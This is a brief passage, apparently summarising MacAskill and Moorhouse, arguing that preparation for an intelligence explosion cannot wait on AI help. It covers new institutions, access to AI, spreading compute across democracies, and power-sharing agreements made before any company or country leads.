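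Preparation can't wait for AI that could help if the problem will come first, or if the solution takes a long time for reasons that AI can't change. A new agency, for example, has to hire people and win the confidence of courts, and citizens need time to decide whether they trust it. Early choices can also determine who has access to the best AI and whether officials are allowed to use it, so postponing them could mean that the wrong people get its help. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want data centers and chip production spread across several democracies before an intelligence explosion begins.

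The argument is especially strong for agreements about sharing power. While nobody knows which company or country will lead, each has reason to accept rules that would protect it if it lost. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.
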